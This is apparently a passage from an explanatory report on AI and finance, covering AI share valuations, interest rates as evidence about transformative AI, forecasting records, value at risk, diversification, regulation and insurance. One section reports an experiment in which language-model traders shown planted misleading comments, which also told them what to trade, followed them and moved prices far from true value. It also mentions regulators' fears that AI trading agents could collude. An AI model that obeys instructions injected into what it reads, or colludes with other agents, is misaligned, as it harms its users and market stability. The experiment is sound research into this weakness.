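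Low returns after high prices would fit both explanations, but comparing companies' profits with forecasts would help distinguish them. If investors are too optimistic, companies should repeatedly earn less than forecast. If AI shares are insurance, forecasts can be right on average, and people whose jobs are more exposed to AI should hold more AI shares than similar people in safer jobs. None of the studies above tests whether they do.

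For now, expected profits and changing beliefs explain the evidence more easily than insurance does. Sales at some AI companies are growing fast, the observed harm to workers is still small, and wealthy shareholders may well gain from a boom. Optimism could have raised share prices, but high past returns alone don't prove that it did.

AI shares could crash even if today's prices are reasonable, as new research reported in *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?* (Randall, 2026) concludes. In Chen's model, if investors cut their estimate of the yearly chance of a leap from 1% to 0.1%, AI shares would fall by 61% and other shares by 26%.

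The lasting effects of a crash depend partly on its timing. In Caballero's model, if optimism ends before firms have built enough AI capital, the economy loses the extra capital and returns to where it started. If optimism ends later, share prices still fall, but the capital remains and workers earn higher wages than before the boom.

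## Could markets be badly wrong about transformative AI?

Investors reversed their view of software companies within months, so they could also be making a larger mistake about AI as a whole. Chow and colleagues concluded from low interest rates in 2023 that either transformative AI was far off or markets were badly mistaken. If markets were mistaken, anyone who knew better could profit.

### What the argument needs

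The argument's premises are that expecting transformative AI raises interest rates and that bond prices reflect what people know about AI. Chow and colleagues estimated the rise in rates with a simple model in which AI kills everyone in 15% of cases and otherwise raises growth from 1.8% to 30% a year. Without AI, the model's thirty-year real rate is 2.8%.

| Chance that transformative AI arrives | Added to the thirty-year real rate |
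|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3.1 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The actual rate was 1.6%, and Chow and colleagues concluded that markets clearly did not expect transformative AI within ten years. But the last two rows assume that the same yearly odds continue after the first date. With a 50% chance every five years, AI is about 98% likely to arrive before the bond matures. Someone who thought AI had even odds of arriving by 2027, and would otherwise take more than thirty years, should expect it to add only about 2.3 percentage points to the rate. Low rates are therefore stronger evidence against AI being almost certain within thirty years than against it arriving soon.

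The real rate has since risen to about 3%. In this model, a rise of that size would match a little over a 20% chance of AI by 2043, but heavy borrowing in recent years could also explain it.

### A third possibility

Eugene Fama pointed out in 1970 that nobody can test whether a price is right without a model of what it should be. Low rates could mean that the model linking growth to interest rates is wrong, as Maresca's 2026 results and the argument about better goods both suggest. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* thinks new goods have weakened that link but not eliminated it, so low rates are still some evidence that most investors don't expect AGI soon.

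How strongly low interest rates count as evidence against transformative AI arriving depends on both premises. Suppose someone gives it a 50% chance of arriving within thirty years before looking at interest rates. If it isn't coming, rates will certainly be low. If it is coming, rates will be high only if investors have noticed and their expectations raise rates.

| Chance that investors would have noticed | Chance that their expectations would raise rates | Chance of AI after seeing low rates |
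|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 16% |
| 90% | 50% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 43% |
| 20% | 50% | 47% |

Someone who trusts both premises should change their mind a lot, while someone who doubts both should hardly move.

Chow and colleagues argue that investors notice things early. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, investors seem to have identified the responsible firm before any definitive information was public. When the United States announced hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, lithium producers' shares rose 461%, although lithium's use in the bombs was secret. But in both cases, someone with the right knowledge could profit quickly.

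The record on Covid-19 is more mixed. US shares began to crash on 20 February 2020. One commenter on Chow and colleagues' post recalls friends stocking up on supplies two weeks earlier and thinks the market was slow. Another replies that the crash began just as the virus was clearly spreading in several countries outside China.

A third commenter argued that traders had not assigned any probability to transformative AI, so prices could not reflect one. This claim was more plausible in 2023 than it is now, when Federal Reserve officials publicly disagree about AI's effect on interest rates. But investors can think a lot about AI profits without considering how extinction would affect the value of a bond.

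### Being right too early

Chow and colleagues roughly estimate that a three-percentage-point rise in long-term interest rates would cut the value of US government bonds by about $1 trillion. They doubt that professional investors would pass up the chance to profit from such a large change. Economists use the term "limits to arbitrage" for the obstacles that might stop investors from taking such opportunities.

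Suppose an investor with $40,000 expects rates to rise and sells short $100,000 of long-term bonds, whose price moves like that of a single payment due in twenty years. The investor pays the bonds' interest and a borrowing fee but earns some interest on the cash from the sale. Suppose the net cost is $1,500 a year.

| Change in long-term rates | Value of the bonds | Gain or loss before costs |
|---|---|---|
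| Up 3 points | $54,900 | +$45,100 |
| None | $100,000 | 0 |
| Down 1 point | $122,100 | −$22,100 |

If rates fall by one point in the first year, the investor has only $16,400 left after costs. A broker who requires at least $25,000 as security will close the position. Rates might then rise to three points above where they started, but the investor will have lost most of the money despite being right. A position one fifth as large would have survived but gained only about $9,000.

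Waiting also costs the investor $15,000 over ten years, a third of the possible gain. If rates rise only at the end of that period, the investor needs better than a one-in-three chance of being right to expect a profit.

Professional investors have more money but often can't wait as long for a bet to pay off. Clients tend to withdraw from a fund that loses money for several years, whatever its manager expects later. A commenter on Chow and colleagues' post says that the trading firm Jane Street doesn't make multi-year bets on interest rates, so a trader there who wanted to make one would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere.

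Some investors could trade against a mispriced bond without facing these obstacles. An insurer that already owns long-term bonds can swap them for short-term ones without borrowing anything or meeting a broker's margin requirements. Limits to arbitrage can explain why a few convinced investors fail to move bond prices, but if large bondholders shared their view, prices would probably move.

### A bet that nobody can collect

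If AI brings a boom, an investor who has shorted bonds can profit even if nobody else saw it coming, because interest rates should rise once growth does. But the profit will be less useful if the investor is already consuming more by then. With risk aversion of 2, if the investor's consumption doubles, a gain of $45,100 is worth only as much to them as $11,300 would be today.

Extinction is different because a contract that pays out when it happens would be worthless, however likely extinction is. Suppose the contract pays $1 million the day after humanity dies out. Nobody who knew what was coming would buy it on the last day, because they couldn't collect. Nobody would buy it the day before either, because they couldn't resell it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day.

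Selling bonds short can pay off before an AI catastrophe if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the profit. Chow and colleagues accept that the trade fails if AI kills everyone overnight. They argue that anyone who refuses it for this reason must both expect a very sudden disaster and doubt that markets would foresee it.

The usual case for trusting prices is that a few well-informed investors can normally correct them, because they expect to profit from doing so. This case is weaker if those investors expect sudden extinction, since they then have no reason to trade. They can only save less themselves, which has almost no effect on world interest rates. Rates would rise only if a very large number of people saved less, so low rates are better evidence of what ordinary savers believe than of what the best-informed investors believe.

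### Borrowing against the end

A person can gain from borrowing even if no one else changes their mind. In Chow and colleagues' example, someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of dying out within a year borrows $10 at no interest. On average, they expect to repay only $5. They would expect to gain from the loan at any interest rate below 100%.

There is much less to gain from borrowing when the risk is lower. Leaving aside growth and impatience, if the yearly chance of extinction is 2%, the loan is worth taking only at a real interest rate below about 2%, and few households can borrow that cheaply. If the yearly chance is 10%, the limit is about 11%, and an ordinary mortgage looks very attractive.

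Lenders also want income or property as security, so people who are worried about AI still can't borrow much more. Those who do borrow can spend the money sooner, but they are no safer, and they will be in debt if they survive. Chow and colleagues suggest that donors could borrow to pay for AI safety research now. The better that research works, the more likely the donors are to survive and have to repay the loan.

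### Cowen's challenge

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people who fear AI should make a small bet against the stock market. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he recommends spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options and keeping the rest in shares. A put is the right to sell at a fixed price, and these would pay out only if the market fell a long way. He argues that many AI disasters would frighten investors well before everyone died. Since few worried people buy the puts, he suspects they don't really expect things to be so bad.

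Cowen is answering the writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some chance that it kills everyone. For Chivers, short selling would be a terrible idea in the first case and pointless in the second. Someone with similar views might expect the following from $100 of shares:

| Outcome | Probability | Value of the shares | Profit from selling short | Payment from a put at $70 |
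|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 60% | $200 | −$100 | 0 |
| Ordinary year | 30% | $107 | −$7 | 0 |
| Crash with survivors | 5% | $50 | +$50 | $20 |
| Sudden extinction | 5% | – | – | – |
| Average | | | −$59.60 | $1 |

Chivers is right about short selling, which loses almost $60 on average, and a put avoids this problem, as Cowen says. A put that costs $1.50 loses money on average, as most insurance does, but it is worth up to $4 to a buyer with risk aversion of 2 whose consumption would halve in a crash.

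They disagree mainly about how a disaster would unfold. If the whole 10% chance of disaster were a chance of sudden extinction, the put would be worthless. Even someone who expects a warning should buy puts only if they think a crash is more likely, or would hurt them more, than the price reflects. Cowen therefore can't infer much about people's beliefs from the fact that they don't own puts.

Timing is a problem for puts too, because they expire and the buyer has to keep replacing them. Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* considers asking a bank for a custom contract, such as a swap with no end date that pays after an AI catastrophe. Someone with a few million dollars might be able to get one, but the essay concludes that no bet is available to people who can't predict how or when disaster would happen.

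People who worry about AI have placed bets, but mostly on share prices rising. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, recalls that they advised him to buy Nvidia shares, among other things, and that some recommend options that pay if the whole market soars. They expect AI to become extremely powerful, so an investor with the opposite view would think AI is a bubble. Cowen calls bets on rising prices easy, because shares tend to earn a normal return even if the buyer's theory is wrong. Such bets also aren't evidence that the buyer fears extinction, since an optimist would buy the same shares.

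### The forecasters' record

If informed people can't predict AI progress, there is less reason to expect market prices to reflect it accurately. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a small margin.

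| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
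| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The forecasters did better over shorter periods. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the top FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low, but most of the others were fairly close. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may even turn out to be too high.

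Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy have held up better so far. Most forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds none. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but economic growth of only 2.5% a year. Typical official and private forecasts were 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

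The experts expected growth of only about 4% even if AI surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks. They thought the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall, or around 10 million jobs. They disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive.

These answers suggest another explanation for low interest rates. Investors may expect very capable AI soon but not explosive growth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also treats this combination as coherent. Two extra percentage points of growth would raise interest rates by about one point based on the ratio in Chow and colleagues' data, or by two points in their 2023 model. A bond investor who agreed with these experts would see little wrong with a real rate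 of 3%.

### Does a bad forecast mean a bad price?

A price can be wrong without the market being inefficient. Chow and colleagues themselves think the current price is almost certainly wrong, and that efficiency only makes it the best available guess. To prove the market was inefficient, a critic would have to show that investors ignored something they could have known at the time.

Todd's scorecard doesn't show this. Superforecasters answer survey questions, whereas share prices depend on people with money at stake, who may have been more optimistic. The five misses may also amount to little more than one surprise. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. It did, and that made the forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue all too low.

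A large forecasting error can also have a small effect on a price. OpenAI and Anthropic passed the superforecasters' revenue figure at least five months early. If all their future profits arrived five months early, and investors required a 10% return, the companies would be worth about 4% more. They would be worth far more if investors concluded that profits would grow faster for many years, but one early milestone is weak evidence of that.

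Underestimating AI's capability matters for bonds only if capability leads to faster growth or a greater risk of extinction. A bond investor who expected in 2023 that AI would solve no major problem in mathematics before 2054 could still have been right about GDP so far.

However, the mathematics forecast weakens the case for trusting markets about distant events. The researchers' median answer of 2054 was wrong by 28 years on a question in their own field, and bond traders had no obvious way to know better. Economists have also expected transformative AI later than AI researchers have. In one survey cited by Chow and colleagues, the economists' median date for human-level AI was after 2070, while the AI researchers' was before 2050. If investors took their views from economists, long-term rates could have been low in 2023 because almost everyone shared the same mistake, without any trader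 ignoring evidence.

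## Which risks could still be measured, spread or insured?

A bank has to estimate the risk of its positions every day, usually from past returns, so it can't wait for better forecasts of AI before deciding how much it can afford to lose.

### What past returns can measure

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, often 1%. A simple way to estimate it is to apply the price changes of each of the last 500 trading days to today's portfolio and take the fifth-largest loss. If a $100 million portfolio's daily returns follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%, its 1% VaR is about $2.3 million.

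Suppose AI then makes the economy less predictable and the standard deviation triples. Losses above $2.3 million now occur on 22% of days instead of 1%. The estimate catches up slowly, because most of the 500 days still come from the calm period:

| Trading days since the change | Typical VaR estimate | True VaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.3 million | $7.0 million |
| 25 | $2.9 million | $7.0 million |
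| 100 | $4.9 million | $7.0 million |
| 250 | $6.2 million | $7.0 million |
| 500 | $7.0 million | $7.0 million |

A single sudden leap is harder to capture. If a leap that costs the portfolio 40% in a day has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 90% chance that ten years of data won't contain one. Even a bank that knew these odds would report almost the same VaR, because the chance on any day is only 0.004%. Bank regulators have been moving to expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, which reflects how large the worst losses are. But including the leap would raise that average by only about $60,000.

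VaR limits can also cause the selling they are supposed to protect against. If a fund is at its VaR limit of $2.3 million and measured volatility doubles, it must sell half its portfolio. Funds that estimate risk from the same prices will have to sell at about the same time, which makes prices even more volatile.

### Odds that nobody knows

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. A fire insurer knows roughly how many houses burn down each year, but nobody has a similar record for leaps in AI. Thirty years without such a leap would be consistent with any yearly chance up to about 10%, at the usual 5% significance level. This range assumes the chance is the same every year.

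An investor can still assign a probability, as Wachter and Wachter did with their coin flip. For one bet, a guess at the odds works much like known odds, but the difference matters when someone takes many similar bets. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 AI systems, each with a 10% chance of causing a claim this year. If the failures are independent, the insurer will probably get between 80 and 120 claims. If the chance is equally likely to be 5% or 15% for every system, the insurer should still expect 100 claims, but it will get about 50 or about 150. Covering more systems doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because the same unknown chance applies to all of them.

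Stress tests don't require probabilities. A regulator describes a disaster and asks whether banks would survive it. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026*, for example, includes a hypothetical fall in AI share prices that starts in the United States. Stress tests suit a leap in AI better than VaR does, but they depend on someone thinking of the right disaster in advance.

### The limit of diversification

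Holding many different assets removes only the risk that they don't share. If a fund holds n equal positions, each with volatility σ, and every pair has a correlation of ρ, then:

portfolio volatility = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

As n grows, the second term disappears and volatility approaches σ√ρ. With σ at 20%:

| Number of positions | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
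| 10 | 6.3% | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 6.6% | 14.2% |
| No limit | 0 | 6.3% | 14.1% |

When the correlation between positions is 0.5, a fund with thousands of them is no better diversified than one with two independent positions. Correlations also tend to rise in a crisis. If a fund has 100 positions whose measured correlation was 0.1 in calm years, a jump to 0.5 more than doubles the fund's volatility, even if no single position has become riskier.

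Even an index fund is now less diversified than it looks. According to the Bank of England, AI companies make up about half of the S&P 500's value, up from about a quarter in 2022. The S&P 500 is about half of the world's stock market by value, so these companies account for about a quarter of the world total. Government bonds may not offset a fall in AI companies' shares. In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, an article for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) warn that higher bond yields could depress the value of AI-related assets. Higher yields also lower the price of existing bonds, so a fund that held both could lose on both at once.

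### Do better models trade more alike?

Prices also move together when traders make similar decisions. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, preprint, 3 September 2026) tests whether language models become more alike as they become more capable.

In one study, researchers gave seven AI models 64 trading scenarios with different price trends, volatility, analysts' views and gaps between a share's price and its value. The researchers removed the part of each model's orders that the price gap explained, then compared the remainders across models. The remainders were more highly correlated between more capable models. Capability and whether two models had the same developer together explained 47 to 58% of the differences in correlation between pairs, depending on how capability was measured. Having the same developer made no clear difference.

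The variance of the remainder was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 however many models were averaged. That implies a correlation between models of a little under 0.5, so averaging over many models removes less than a third of the volatility.

The evidence that greater capability makes models more similar is limited. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent and the result is less certain than the p-values suggest. Greater similarity also need not mean greater risk, because better models may make smaller errors. If ρ rises from 0.3 to 0.5 while σ falls from 20% to 15%, the floor on volatility falls slightly, from 11.0% to 10.6%. Ross and colleagues show that the correlation rises with capability, but not that the floor does.

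Similarity between models reduces risk when the models are right. In a second experiment, copies of one model traded alongside noise traders in a share whose value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price stayed closer to the value as models made up more of the market. When all the traders were models, the average gap between price and value was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini was the least capable of the three but traded most aggressively against mispricing.

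The researchers then showed every model the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30% too high. In a market made up entirely of models, the price was now five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of noise traders.

| | Orders that pushed the price towards its true value, neutral comments | Same, misleading comments |
|---|---|---|
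| Gemini | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 42% |

This was a harsh test. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so the results partly reflect how readily the models follow instructions. The noise traders couldn't be fooled because they read nothing. In a real market, traders with other information could bet against the misled models, though there would be fewer such traders if most investors used similar AI.

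Other research also finds that models make similar mistakes. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a study in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. The diversification formula then implies a correlation of about 0.7 between their errors.

### What has happened, and what regulators fear

Most official warnings about AI traders still describe hypothetical scenarios. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no current systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten market liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

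Many financial firms now use AI agents, but few give them broad autonomy. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports an October survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Among firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support human decisions. In response to another question, 46% reported using agents that could act within set limits, 22% agents with conditional autonomy and only 2% agents with broad autonomy. These agents may rarely be used for trading. In *Agents of change*, a speech given in June, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

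Fast selling by heavily indebted investors, by contrast, has already happened. In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that hedge funds reducing their debts seemed to have contributed to a rise in French government bond yields. The effect on other markets was limited, and the report does not attribute the selling to AI agents. But hedge funds have also borrowed heavily to buy shares. The Bank reported in July that the balances on their share-trading accounts with brokers had grown by about 40% in a year to a record, and that their positions had become more concentrated in sectors such as semiconductors.

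Some funds have to sell whenever prices fall. For example, an exchange-traded fund that aims to double the market's daily return might hold $200 of shares, bought with $100 from investors and $100 of borrowed money. If shares fall by 10%, the holding is worth $180 and the investors' part is worth $80, so the fund must sell $20 of shares to get back to twice $80. US funds of this general kind hold about $200 billion. If they all worked like this one, a 10% fall would force them to sell $20 billion of shares that day. Ordinary exchange-traded share funds hold far more, about $15 trillion, but they don't have to sell when prices fall.

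Vamvakidis and Wu count 14 financing deals between AI companies and their suppliers since 2023, in which companies received about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. Trouble at one of these companies could spread to its partners, but that spread is hypothetical.

Regulators have described three other ways in which AI could cause simultaneous losses:

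- Shared models: the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that a flaw in a widely used model could lead many banks to misprice the same kinds of loan.
- Shared suppliers: in a 2025 case study, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together regulators from major economies, examined banks' reliance on a few AI suppliers that may be hard to replace, according to FSB (2025). The closest real event is the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which disrupted companies around the world but involved security software rather than an AI model.
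- Shared reactions: customers' agents could move deposits out of a bank before it or its regulator had time to respond. Business Quarter notes that this could happen even if every agent did what its owner wanted.

### Remedies that don't depend on a forecast

The FSB (2026) has proposed 12 practices for financial firms that use AI, including board oversight, human supervision and plans for the loss of a supplier (Orrick, 2026). The FSB does not intend the practices as an international standard, according to the law firm Linklaters.

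These practices mostly manage the risks of one firm at a time. If every bank carefully tests the available models and picks the best, they may all pick the same one. A second supplier would protect a bank from an outage, but perhaps not from a shared error, since models from different developers were no less alike than models from the same developer in Ross and colleagues' experiment.

Breeden suggests system-wide measures, such as circuit breakers or kill switches that regulators could use to limit or stop trading if faulty AI caused a crash. A pause would give people time to discover that a story was false. But it would also prevent people who needed cash from selling, and traders who saw a halt coming might rush to sell first. Breeden also asks whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions after an operational failure, as in a Ukrainian programme launched in 2022.

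The Bank of England is also working with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) on Project Logos. The project puts AI portfolio managers in a simulated market to find out which features of their design cause herding. Regulators could then test a remedy in the simulation before using it on a real market. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) supports this focus on design with a theoretical argument that the danger depends less on how intelligent the agents are than on how firms distribute, connect and govern them.

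*IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (Geng and Liu, 2026) reports that the IMF recommends limits on debt in AI, private credit and other finance outside the banks, and on funds that promise investors quick withdrawals but hold assets that are slow to sell. These limits are probably the most dependable of the remedies, because they work without anyone knowing what will cause the next fall in prices. An investor without debts can still lose money, but no lender can force them to sell.

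### When can an insurer take the risk?

Insurance works best when losses are accidental, when past claims show how common they are, and when customers suffer them at different times. AI losses may hit many customers at the same time, even when they meet the first two conditions.

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, $130 million will cover the claims in almost every year. But if all the customers use one AI model and it fails for everyone at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year.

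The insurer gets this money from premiums and from investors, who want, say, an extra 10% a year for putting their capital at risk. Leaving out running costs:

| | Expected yearly claims | Money the insurer must have available | Premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent losses | $100 million | $130 million | $10,270 |
| One shared failure | $100 million | $10 billion | $100,000 |

A 1% chance of losing $1 million has an average cost of $10,000. Few customers would pay $100,000 for protection against it, so the risk is uninsurable if insurers must charge that much.

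Real AI losses fall between these extremes. A chatbot that promises one customer the wrong refund causes an isolated loss, and insurers can learn from many such cases. A flaw in a hiring system could affect applicants to every employer that uses it. The legal blog Policyholder Pulse lists a class action against the software company Workday over alleged discrimination by AI, along with lawsuits over misleading statements about AI.

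Most business insurance policies last only a year, which gives insurers some protection against changing odds. If AI becomes more dangerous, they can raise the price at the next renewal or stop offering cover. Customers therefore risk losing insurance when it becomes most useful.

### What insurers are excluding

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from ordinary policies. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for general liability insurance, which covers businesses against claims for injury and damage. According to the law firm Fenwick, one exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI.

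Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a broad definition of generative AI, which covers any machine-learning system that can "create content or responses". An insurer and a customer could easily disagree about whether a program that approves loans creates a response.

The insurer Berkley has gone further with what it calls "absolute" AI exclusions. According to Policyholder Pulse, they apply to policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and the management of employee benefit plans.

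It is less clear how many customers have lost cover. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have moved from discussing AI exclusions to using them. But Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that how widely they were being used might not be known until policies came up for renewal. Other policies may still pay. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), for example, a company's cyber or property insurance may cover the business it loses if an AI failure stops its deliveries.

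Exclusions may be temporary. Fenwick compares AI with cyberattacks, which older policies covered without mentioning them. Insurers first excluded these losses and then sold separate cyber insurance. AI insurance could follow the same path once insurers have enough claims to set a price, unless the models change too fast for old claims to be useful.

### Sharing the largest losses

Insurers could pass some of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. An insurer might raise $200 million from investors and put it in safe assets. If a specified disaster happens, the insurer keeps the money. Otherwise, the investors get it back with interest and an extra payment for taking the risk. The insurer has the cash in advance, so it doesn't depend on the investors being able to pay after a disaster.

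Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely cause a stock market crash, but a large AI failure might well cause one. If a bond has a 2% yearly chance of losing everything and the disaster wouldn't otherwise affect its investors, an extra 2% a year covers their expected loss. If the same disaster would cut their consumption by 20%, investors with risk aversion of 2 would want about 3.1%. They would probably want even more because nobody knows whether the chance is 2%.

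The contract also needs an event that everyone can verify, such as a named cloud provider being offline for 24 hours. A contract tied to that event would pay nothing to a bank whose AI had been approving bad loans for a year without any outage.

Governments can take on larger losses because they can borrow after a disaster instead of holding capital beforehand. Private insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the United States has backed it since 2002. If a government paid all losses above $1 billion in the shared-failure example, the insurer would need $1 billion instead of $10 billion, and its premium would fall from $100,000 to $10,000. The government could charge another $9,000 per policy to cover its expected cost, and the customer would still pay only $19,000 in total.

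However, cheap public cover could make AI developers careless if they all paid the same price regardless of their safety record. US nuclear law partly addresses this problem by making reactor owners share the cost of a major accident at any reactor. A similar pool for AI developers would give each a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety.

A government could easily pay $10 billion after a software failure. Replacing the lost wages of a large part of the workforce would cost far more, and even a government could afford it only by taxing the owners of AI. Insurance against extinction, like a bet on it, would be useless because no one would be left to collect, so the money would have to go to prevention.
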